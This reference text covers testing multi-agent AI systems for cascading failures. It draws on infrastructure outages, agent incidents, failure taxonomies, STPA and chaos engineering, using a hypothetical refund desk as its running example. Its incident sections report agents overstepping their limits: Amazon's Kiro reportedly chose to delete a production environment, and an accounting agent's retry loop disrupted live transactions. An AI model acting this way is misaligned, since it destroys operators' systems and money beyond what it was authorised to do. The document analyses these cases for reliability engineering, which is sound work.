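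DynamoDB's own errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than fourteen, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). During the database outage, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost many of its leases, which are its records of which servers it can use. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this problem, and ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

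New virtual servers then started before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing working capacity from service and then restoring it. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal.

In the **flash crash of 6 May 2010**, the interacting parts were trading programs that belonged to different firms. According to a joint report by two US regulators, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

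High-frequency trading firms bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 4,500, even if no more long-term buyers have arrived. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported the regulators' warning that high volume does not reliably show that a market can absorb sales. Futures prices fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading interrupted the loop, and prices then began to recover.

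**The North American blackout of 14 August 2003.** According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm without alerting the operators. When the main alarm server failed, a backup took over the program, which was still stalled, and soon failed too.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more current onto other lines. Neighbouring operators phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms on their screens and did not act in time. Just before 4:06 pm, a protective device reacted to an overload on another major line as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line. The cascade then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven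 minutes and left roughly 50 million people without power. It stopped when the network had split into separate islands, some of which could still balance supply and demand.

The failures in this section are useful for agent testing because of how the parts were connected, even though most of them, including the blackout, did not require a language model. The FirstEnergy operators were a check on the system, but they relied on an alarm that could fail silently. The reviewer at the refund desk has the same weakness if it checks a payment only against the records agent's summary.

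### The cluster of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had large outages within about a week. Many people online blamed AI agents. Timing alone is not enough evidence to treat such outages as one cascade.

Microsoft's outage contained a cascade. On 12 November, the gateway servers that carry traffic to its Exchange Online email service stopped responding. Microsoft (2026) attributes this to a latent Windows defect in a configuration that Exchange Online used. Reduced server capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams communications service, and peak demand in North America together exposed the defect. In the company's view, this combination would have been within normal operating limits without the defect.

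Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary report, which account administrators could read. According to the report, an update in July introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran only on older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible. In November, processes on the newer servers stalled while competing for the same locked resources.

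With nearly 14% of capacity out of service, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic, not counting any from Teams. When a server stalled, the traffic system sent its users to healthy servers, which made those more likely to stall too. In less than two hours, over 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. With demand unchanged, the rest would have faced more than five times their normal traffic. Separations between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but another problem prevented this.

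The engineers first had to explain why load was so high. About three hours after a high-priority alert, they concluded that total traffic had not grown and that the remaining servers were also handling the missing servers' traffic. Restarting servers helped only briefly, because they stalled again when traffic returned. A test that restarts one server on an idle network would have made restarting look like an effective fix.

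The other organisations described different problems. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the FAA's trouble involved a router in Arkansas and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI or agents.

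Even the number of outages was less unusual than it seemed. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures from Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems. It received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends on how many people notice a problem and complain, so one failure of a very popular service can produce more reports than several smaller failures.

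The two outages were not stages of one cascade under the repair test from the start of this reference, because fixing Microsoft's gateways would not have put aircraft back in the air. A common cause is harder to rule out. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that organisations were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before, and AI tools have greatly increased the number of flaws they find. He linked the National Security Agency's outage directly to patches that followed an October alert about PHP, a widely used programming language. That alert cannot explain the defect at Microsoft, because the defect dates from July. The public descriptions of the other outages have too little detail to show whether hurried patching contributed.

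AI could therefore have raised the risk of some of these outages even if no agent caused any of them. Incidents in which an agent took the damaging action are a different kind of evidence, and they require records of what the agent did.

### Patterns a test should reproduce

Several features recur in these outages that ordinary component tests would tend to leave out.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | How a test can reproduce it |
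|---|---|---|
| Routine work meets high demand | Cleared caches at peak hours in September; reduced capacity and shifted traffic in November | Restart parts and empty their stores while the system is busy |
| Failed work creates more work | Retries in May; lease renewals at AWS | Make every call fail, then count the repeated attempts |
| Protection adds to the failure | Restarts in September; rerouting in November; protective switches in 2003 | Leave automatic recovery on, and cut off a dependency that is itself healthy |
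| A signal means something else under stress | Trading volume in 2010; silent alarms in 2003 | Record what operators and checking agents see, and compare it with the true state |
| Recovery is temporary | Lower traffic in May; restarted servers in November | Restore full demand after a repair and keep watching |

Testers may stop a test too soon if a system recovers only temporarily. Microsoft describes an outage in its East US region on 24 April 2026, when engineers reversed a faulty update in one zone and service there recovered by 15:03 UTC. At 21:02 the zone became unstable again, and the engineers discovered that the reversal had not reached all of its machines. A test that stopped an hour after the first recovery would have recorded a success.

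Backups need testing under the same conditions as the parts they replace. In the April outage, an automatic switch to a backup copy failed, partly because the faulty update also slowed the creation of copies. Microsoft's West US 2 region had a cooling failure on 29 May after lightning cut mains power to data centres in all three of its zones. The generators started correctly, but parts of the cooling systems in more than one zone locked themselves off, and rising temperatures shut down equipment. Although the zones were separate, their cooling systems shared a weakness. Two agents that back each other up have a similar problem if they run on the same model.

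That cooling failure overlapped with the Azure OpenAI outage of the same day, but Microsoft does not connect them in its accounts. Anyone looking only at the times could easily have assumed that they were related.

Combinations of faults are the hardest pattern to test because their number grows so quickly. A list of 20 possible faults contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Microsoft's November outage happened only because a defect coincided with three operating conditions. No team can try every group at several levels of demand, so outage reports are valuable partly because they help teams choose which to try first. For the refund desk, a sensible early test would combine a slow database, a restarted records agent and a busy afternoon.

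### The limits of outage reports

Microsoft's September review goes directly from the failed database connections to the health check, but the engineers needed more than four hours to link the two, with several other explanations still open. A reader of the review already knows which clue mattered. People taking part in a test based on it would have the same advantage if they knew which fault to expect, and their speed in finding it would then show little about how well the monitoring would help them in a real outage.

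Published reports also overrepresent large events. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets further conditions, such as the failure of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. Small cascades that die out rarely meet that standard, so estimating the branching model's R from published outages would give too high a value.

Most of the accounts here come from the companies whose systems failed, which have the best access to the evidence but also choose what to disclose. Outsiders can seldom check what they say. Their explanations also change. The interim account of the May outage still listed the 12:17 change as a mitigation, and did not mention the new error reporting or the 48 retries. Microsoft's preliminary report on the November outage attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue, while its final report attributed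 it to planned maintenance. Such revisions are normal in an investigation, but they make early reports a poor basis for a catalogue of causes.

An independent inquiry can also leave the importance of each cause in dispute, even when it documents the sequence of events well. Bart Chilton, a member of one of the two agencies that investigated the flash crash, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Markets were already nervous about Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce before the large sale began. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry.

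The most serious limit is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody has published a count of updates that cleared caches at peak hours and did no harm, or of services with database-dependent health checks that have never entered a restart loop. As Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker, "No one notices when things go right." Without those counts, a report can show that a mechanism is possible and how it worked once, but not how much it raises the risk of an outage.

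A few reports allow a partial comparison between conditions in which a system failed and conditions in which it did not. The update behind Microsoft's November outage had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and the one behind the April outage had already reached other regions without the same failure, so neither update was enough to cause an outage by itself. Microsoft points to the large size of the affected zones in April and to the combination of load and capacity in November, but each failure differed from normal operation in several ways at once. Engineers would have to recreate the conditions and change them one at a time to find out which differences mattered.

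## Incidents and failure records from deployed AI agents

When an AI agent does damage, the cause may be a cascade or a single bad action by an agent with very wide permissions. Engineers can often prevent a single bad action by narrowing the agent's permissions, and they can look for it by testing that agent alone. Finding a cascade requires testing the connected system. Public accounts often leave out the details that would show which of the two happened.

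### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent then decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack quotes a senior employee as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

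A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but Amazon in a published reply blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access by agents.

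Amazon denied that AI was to blame but not that Kiro deleted the environment, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, the outage probably required both the agent's choice and the engineer's permissions. Kiro would have had to ask first if the permissions had been narrower, and someone might have refused. The broad permissions would also have done no harm that day if Kiro had made a more cautious choice.

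As Amazon points out, a person with the same permissions could also delete an environment, but an agent might do so more or less often than a person would. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Checking this would require error counts for similar work done with and without agents.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder, however, reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the incident happened in an internal system.

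Based on the public evidence, one agent with wide permissions caused the December interruption by taking a bad action. Amazon says computing, storage and databases kept working, and none of these reports describes problems spreading to other services. A cascade inside Cost Explorer could still have prolonged the outage. AWS's internal report might show whether one did, but the company never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

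### The accounting agent

A loop is easier to see in a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy. Much of the report concerns attackers, as the summary by Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, makes clear, but nobody attacked this agent. An unnamed financial-services company had given it the job of reconciling anomalies in an accounting ledger, with permission to read and change the billing databases. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes what happened:

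1. The agent came across a corrupted null value. (A null normally marks an empty field.)
2. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, and the tool failed.
3. It tried again and again to correct the record, making more paid calls with each attempt.
4. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, and it disrupted live business transactions.

This was a small cascade in which a bad value affected a tool, then the agent, then the company's transactions. It needed only one agent, and wide permissions made it worse. Churchill points out that the job required the agent to read ledgers and at most propose changes. Without write access to the databases, it could still have wasted money but could not have altered live data.

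The loop may not have been metastable in the strict sense, since nothing in Churchill's account suggests that anyone repaired the corrupted value while the agent was running. A tester could check by repairing the value mid-loop. If the agent then finishes normally, the bad value was keeping the loop going. If the agent keeps looping, perhaps because its notes are now full of failed attempts, the loop is sustaining itself.

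Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends a hard limit that the system checks before every paid call. At the average rate in this incident, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent within 48 seconds, at a cost of about $670. An alert on spending would have come too late, because AWS can log a call within minutes but its cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Even an alert that reacted to the calls themselves after five minutes would have let the agent spend more than $4,000.

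In another of Mandiant's cases, the compromise spread much further. An intruder took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a poisoned software package. Ordinary self-copying malware, rather than the assistant, then spread the infection through about 100 of the company's code repositories, and another employee later installed an infected package.

Cascades between agents also occur outside experiments designed to study how errors spread. In AI Village, for example, agents searched for a contact list that did not exist. OpenAI has also described a July 2026 incident in which many agents influenced one another through a shared channel.

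### MAST: a catalogue of symptoms

Companies rarely publish the step-by-step record of an agent incident. Researchers have therefore built collections of execution traces, which are logs of the messages, tool calls and results in each run. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and six experts annotated the traces. They used grounded theory, in which annotators start without fixed categories, note what went wrong, group similar notes and revise the definitions as they read more. This produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It came from close analysis of 150 traces, according to the conference version of the paper, and the researchers then applied it to more than 1,600.

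MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The records agent looks up the same order again and again. |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The records agent sees that the total is in pence but leaves this out of its summary. |
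| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | The reviewer approves a £4,500 refund on a £45 order. |

The human coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a failure mode occurs in 10% of traces, two coders who each applied the label at random at that rate would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of traces. A kappa of 0.88 then means the actual coders agreed on about 98%.

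That figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled all 1,642 traces. Cemri and colleagues measured the model's agreement with human labels at a kappa of 0.77, which is good but lower. Estimates of how common each failure mode is therefore also reflect the model's labelling errors.

Coders can also agree on a label without knowing what caused the problem. The records agent might repeat a lookup because the database is slow, its instructions lack a stopping rule or it cannot read the result. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring, links agents' drift from the task to causes as different as hallucination, poisoned memory and hidden instructions in material an agent reads. A list of the failure modes in a trace also doesn't show whether one led to another, which a tester would need to know to identify a cascade.

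Some of these symptoms are common even in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out diagnostic investigations. Incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode:

- With the model Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.
- With Kimi-K2, it appeared in 83% and 43%.
- With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% and 50%.

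If half of all runs fail, a run with this symptom has an estimated failure chance of just over 80% for Gemini-3-Flash, but only about 65% for GPT-OSS-120B. An alarm that went off at every incorrect check would often interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

MAST also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their own private information. Three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) have no counterpart there, and some new failures have no match in MAST. Other modes change meaning. For example, if a customer's agent withheld a damaging detail while negotiating with a shop's refund desk, the shop might consider that a failure, while the customer might consider it loyal service.

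### AgentFail: from symptoms to causes

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises MAST for cataloguing symptoms that give developers little help with repairs. Its own dataset, AgentFail, contains 307 failed runs of ten workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users can connect agents and tools with little programming. Three annotators looked for the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest action whose correction would make the run succeed. This is close to the repair test for telling a cascade from other patterns.

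In 32% of the failures, the decisive error and the visible symptom were in different parts of the workflow. In more than 10%, the distance between them exceeded 40% of the workflow's length. Most causes lay within a single agent, most commonly poor prompts and limits of knowledge or reasoning. Component tests could in principle catch many of these causes. Causes in the connections between parts were less common but harder to repair, except for missing input checks, which developers could often add.

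Reading the logs was not a reliable way to find the decisive error. An automatic method that analysed only the trace and the workflow's settings located it correctly 46.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when the method also replaced a suspect output with a corrected one and reran the workflow. Testers therefore have good reason to save enough of each run to restart it from the middle.

AgentFail has since become a benchmark for repair tools. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) uses it and 136 more failures from n8n, another workflow platform. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) note that MAST, AgentFail and similar collections mainly analyse failures after they happen. Testers can use these collections, like outage reports, to help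 decide which faults to test first.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to repair outages. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, argues that agents can already handle most on-call work. He wants them to investigate alerts, fix what they can and page a human only for new kinds of problems, with the evidence already assembled. He doesn't expect most teams to adopt the plan.

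In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that AI agents will fix many problems, but will one day face an incident too complex for them, try to repair it, and make it worse before any human gets involved. Engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs. He can also imagine engineers fighting agents that keep repeating actions that do not work.

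Hochstein's argument starts from Ashby's law, the control theory principle that a controller must itself be complex to handle many different situations. AI agents' complexity could make them good at repairs, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict when something goes wrong. He expects more advanced models to be even harder to predict.

Much depends on whether an agent can recognise in time that a problem is beyond it. The repair experiments by Ma and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. A team of repair agents tried to fix the failed workflows with different amounts of information, and the researchers then re-ran inputs that had previously passed:

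| Information given to the repair agents | Failures repaired | Passing inputs that then failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither location nor cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location only | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| Location and cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

If these rates held across the 307 failures and roughly 1,080 passing inputs, agents without a diagnosis would repair about 50 failures and break about 150 passing inputs. With the location and cause, they would repair about 205 and break about 30. Some inputs may have failed on the second run by chance, but probably no more than the 2.8% seen with full information.

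The experiment supports Hochstein's concern that agents can do harm when they act without a diagnosis, and automatic diagnosis was weak. A language model identified the right cause only 9.6% of the time without help, and 45.6% when given the location and a list of possible causes. The experiment used faulty workflows, not live outages, and it dates from 2025, so current models may do considerably better. It also did not compare the model with human engineers, who make mistakes under pressure too. In the Azure OpenAI outage of September 2026, for example, engineers spent hours on changes that had little effect.

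If the Financial Times is right, the Cost Explorer interruption resembled the start of Hochstein's scenario, since an agent working unsupervised on a problem caused an outage. But the public accounts do not describe a series of failed repairs or engineers struggling against the agent.

A team can test for the rest of the scenario by giving a repair agent a fault its instructions do not cover. At the refund desk, the fault might be that the records agent cannot reach a healthy database. The testers would record how many actions the repair agent takes before it pages someone, whether each action helps, and how long the person needs to work out what happened. They should also check that the person can stop all the agents' repairs at once.

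### How often do such failures happen?

Incident collections, like outage reports, can't show how often agents cause damage because they leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells AI security products, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

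Incident databases add uncertainty about what happened in each case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), its entry on the Cost Explorer interruption, is based on five published items. At least three retell the Financial Times story and another is Amazon's reply, so they are not five independent confirmations. The entry's date is approximate, and an automatic classifier has marked AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. Anyone who uses such labels to count incidents by cause would treat a disputed explanation as settled.

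Trace collections record the number of attempts, but researchers choose the tasks. In AgentFail, 293 of the 307 failures came from the researchers' own runs on 1,387 test inputs, a failure rate of 21%. Across the ten workflows, the rate ranged from 13% for code generation to 62% for program repair, so a different mix of tasks would change the overall rate even if the agents stayed the same. The other 14 failures came from users' public reports, for which the number of attempts is unknown.

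Silent failures are especially likely to be missing from public records. If a refund desk pays £4,500 instead of £45, the customer may not report it. The fault reports that researchers collect from public MCP repositories also cover only problems that someone noticed.

A company that runs agents can estimate its rate of cascading failures by checking a random sample of finished cases, including those that seem successful. If it traced 1,000 refunds from start to finish and found three cascades, its best estimate would be 0.3%, with a plausible range from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The estimate would apply only to conditions during the sampling period, and a few weeks might not include a database outage.

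## Hazard analysis and chaos engineering

A company can deliberately cause a database outage instead of waiting for one, but it first has to choose which of a very large number of possible faults to test. Hazard analysis, which comes from industries such as aviation, helps it choose. It can then run the test using chaos engineering, a method from internet companies.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

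*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) argues that a major accident is almost inevitable in some systems. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and he attributed such accidents to two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene. The refund desk has both properties, because shared memory links agents that appear separate on the task diagram, and money goes out moments after the reviewer approves a request.

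Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" replied that some hazardous operations, such as two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, have very few accidents. They credited agreement across the organisation that both safety and performance are priorities, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and redundancy (spare people and equipment that can take over).

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake, so its good record supports Perrow. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Redundancy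 adds complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

A second reviewer at the refund desk would add redundancy, but would help less than expected if it tended to miss the same errors as the first. Holding every refund above £500 for an hour would loosen the coupling by giving a person time to notice a £4,500 refund on a £45 order, though a few customers would have to wait the hour.

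### STPA: looking for unsafe control

Perrow's two properties help identify which systems need testing, but not which faults to inject. Nancy Leveson, one of his critics mentioned above, developed a method that helps more with choosing faults, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. STPA can therefore find accidents in which every component worked as designed.

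*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Vibration from its unfolding legs triggers the touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer registers a landing and disables the thruster, and the craft crashes. The computer is the controller, and the spacecraft is the process it controls. The controller sends control actions to the process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its internal representation of the state of the process. In this accident, false feedback made the process model wrong, which led to an unsafe control action.

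STPA has four steps, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), an earlier edition of these slides. These steps can be applied to the loop in which the payments agent sends refunds and reads the payments tool's replies.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For the shop, these include losing money and failing to pay a refund it owes. They then list hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as system states that lead to losses under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the shop has refunded more on an order than the customer paid. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that total refunds on an order must never exceed the payment.

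Next, the analysts draw the control structure as a loop. The payments agent is the controller, the state of the customer's refund is the process it controls, and "send refund" is the control action. Feedback comes from the payments tool's confirmation and from notes in shared memory. The agent's process model is whatever its current context implies about how much the shop has already paid.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how "send refund" could be unsafe. The method has four standard prompts for this:

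| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should. | The agent never sends an approved refund because it believes the customer already has the money. |
| The controller acts when it should not. | The agent sends £45 to a customer who has already received it. |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The agent sends the refund before the reviewer has approved it. |
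| The action stops too soon or goes on too long. | The customer paid with two cards, and the agent refunds only one. |

Finally, analysts identify causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The agent could send a second £45 refund because the first confirmation got lost, because the confirmation dropped out of a long context, or because another agent wrote "refund pending" into shared memory after the payment. The agent could also send one request that the software below it delivers twice. A test that only deletes confirmations would cover one of these four scenarios.

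The constraint is useful even if the analysts have missed a scenario. If the payments server checked each request against the card company's record of the original charge, it could block the second £45 refund whatever had caused it, and it would also block the £4,500 refund. The analysts would need a separate constraint to stop the agent from refunding £45 to a customer who isn't entitled to a refund under the shop's rules.

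Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents in a similar way. They ask what each affected person values and treat its opposite as a possible loss. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. They propose rules enforced outside the agent, such as one that blocks private details from outgoing emails. In a formal model of the tools and messages, a checking program found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them, within runs of limited length. This shows that the rules are consistent, but the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce them on a real agent.

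STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team still needs incident records or judgement to decide what to test first. The results also depend on the diagram, so analysts who leave out shared memory will probably miss the stale "refund pending" note.

### How people keep systems working

Researchers in resilience engineering pay more attention to events that a system's diagrams don't cover. Erik Hollnagel argues that safety researchers should study how work normally succeeds as well as why it occasionally fails. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents, observed that complex systems always contain some faults and keep running because people adapt to them. David Woods studies how systems adapt when events exceed the limits their designers planned for.

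STPA and resilience engineering overlap, since STPA can include people as controllers, but they lead to different questions. An STPA analyst would ask which constraint the refund desk needs. A resilience engineer might spend a day with the staff and learn that someone in the finance office looks over the largest refunds every afternoon and phones about any that look odd. This check may not be in any written procedure. If the shop automates the finance office too, it could lose its best protection against the £4,500 refund without any component test results getting worse.

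Tests should include the people who would respond to a real failure. In Azure's September outage, service returned after engineers changed a health check meant to protect the service. A test that ended when automatic recovery failed would have missed that kind of fix.

### Six failure modes and four stages of testing

A list of known problems can also fill gaps in a diagram. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists six failure modes for systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. The examples here apply them to the refund desk.

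| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The records agent misreads a total, and later agents build on it. |
| Communication failure | The policy agent writes "cleared", meaning that the order qualifies. The payments agent takes it to mean that the money has gone. |
| Monoculture collapse | All the agents misread the same date because they run on one model. |
| Conformity bias | The reviewer doubts a refund but approves it because three agents already agree. |
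| Deficient theory of mind | The records agent does not mention a change of currency because it fails to allow for what the policy agent doesn't know. |
| Mixed motives | One agent has a target for speed and another for low refund costs, and they work against each other. |

In the report's example of mixed motives, one imaginary agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to keep cash in the bank. When the second agent starts requiring a senior manager's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A refund desk with a £500 limit should test for similar splitting by checking the total paid on each order as well as each payment.

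Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each exposing the organisation to more possible harm than the last. A team starts with simplified simulations, moves to a realistic but isolated copy of the system, then runs a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally deploys the system with monitoring. If a stage's results conflict with earlier ones, the team should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once it is reduced.

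They also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. If 300 runs produce no failures, the factor should multiply the highest plausible failure rate, about 1%, instead of zero. A safety factor of three would then mean planning for a failure rate of 3%.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix began deliberately causing failures in its streaming service in 2008, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 sources. Its best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shut down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) report in a Netflix article, also called *Chaos Engineering*, that the company's engineers came to routinely design for the loss of a server. Netflix later added monthly exercises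 that simulate the loss of a whole cloud region.

The article describes a procedure for experiments based on this experience. *Automating chaos experiments in production*, by Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), describes how Netflix automated the procedure. One example involves the bookmarks service, which records where each viewer stopped watching.

1. The engineers define the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that start playing each second.
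2. They state a hypothesis: viewers can still start videos when the bookmarks service fails.
3. They choose a realistic fault. Here, every call to the bookmarks service returns an error.
4. They limit the blast radius. The fault affects a random 1% of users, and all experiments together may affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region.
5. They set a stop condition. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data could be five minutes old, so a separate program counts successful and failed video starts every second. The platform ends the experiment if customers suffer too much.
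6. They compare the affected users with another random 1%, whose requests go to an identical group of servers without the fault.

Video starts rise and fall through the day, so without the comparison group, engineers might attribute an ordinary evening dip to the fault or miss damage during a busy hour.

Even with random groups, normal variation can easily hide a fault that affects few customers. If a fault stops playback only on a television brand that 0.2% of customers use, total video starts fall by just 0.2%. Error counts are more sensitive, but one device that keeps failing can raise the count for its whole group. These counts were so noisy that Netflix had to set a much higher threshold for automatic stops based on errors.

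Test results also depend on the form of the fault. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped well. Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the internal directory that other programs use to find them. The tool could inject only one type of error at each point, so the experiment gave little evidence of how the system would handle the missing servers. Similarly, testing the refund desk with a database that returns an error gives little evidence of what happens when the database returns an old order.

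Not everyone agrees that chaos experiments belong in a live service. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners and software companies, and linked only 16 to experimenting in production but 35 to containing the impact. Supporters of live tests argue that copies of a service never reproduce real traffic, while opponents prefer to avoid the risk to customers.

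### Choosing combinations of faults

Loading the Netflix app's opening screen involves dozens of services and hundreds of points where something can fail. Testing every combination of failures would take about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) used a method called lineage-driven fault injection to test far fewer combinations.

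The method starts from a successful result and works backwards to find everything that contributed to it. A fault can prevent success only if it breaks every route by which the system could have succeeded. Suppose a refund normally needs the database, the reviewer and the payments tool:

- The testers disable the database, and the refund still succeeds because the records agent reads a stored copy of the order. They have discovered a second route.
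- They disable the reviewer, and the refund stops.
- They disable the payments tool, and the refund stops.
- They disable the database and the stored copy together, and the refund stops.

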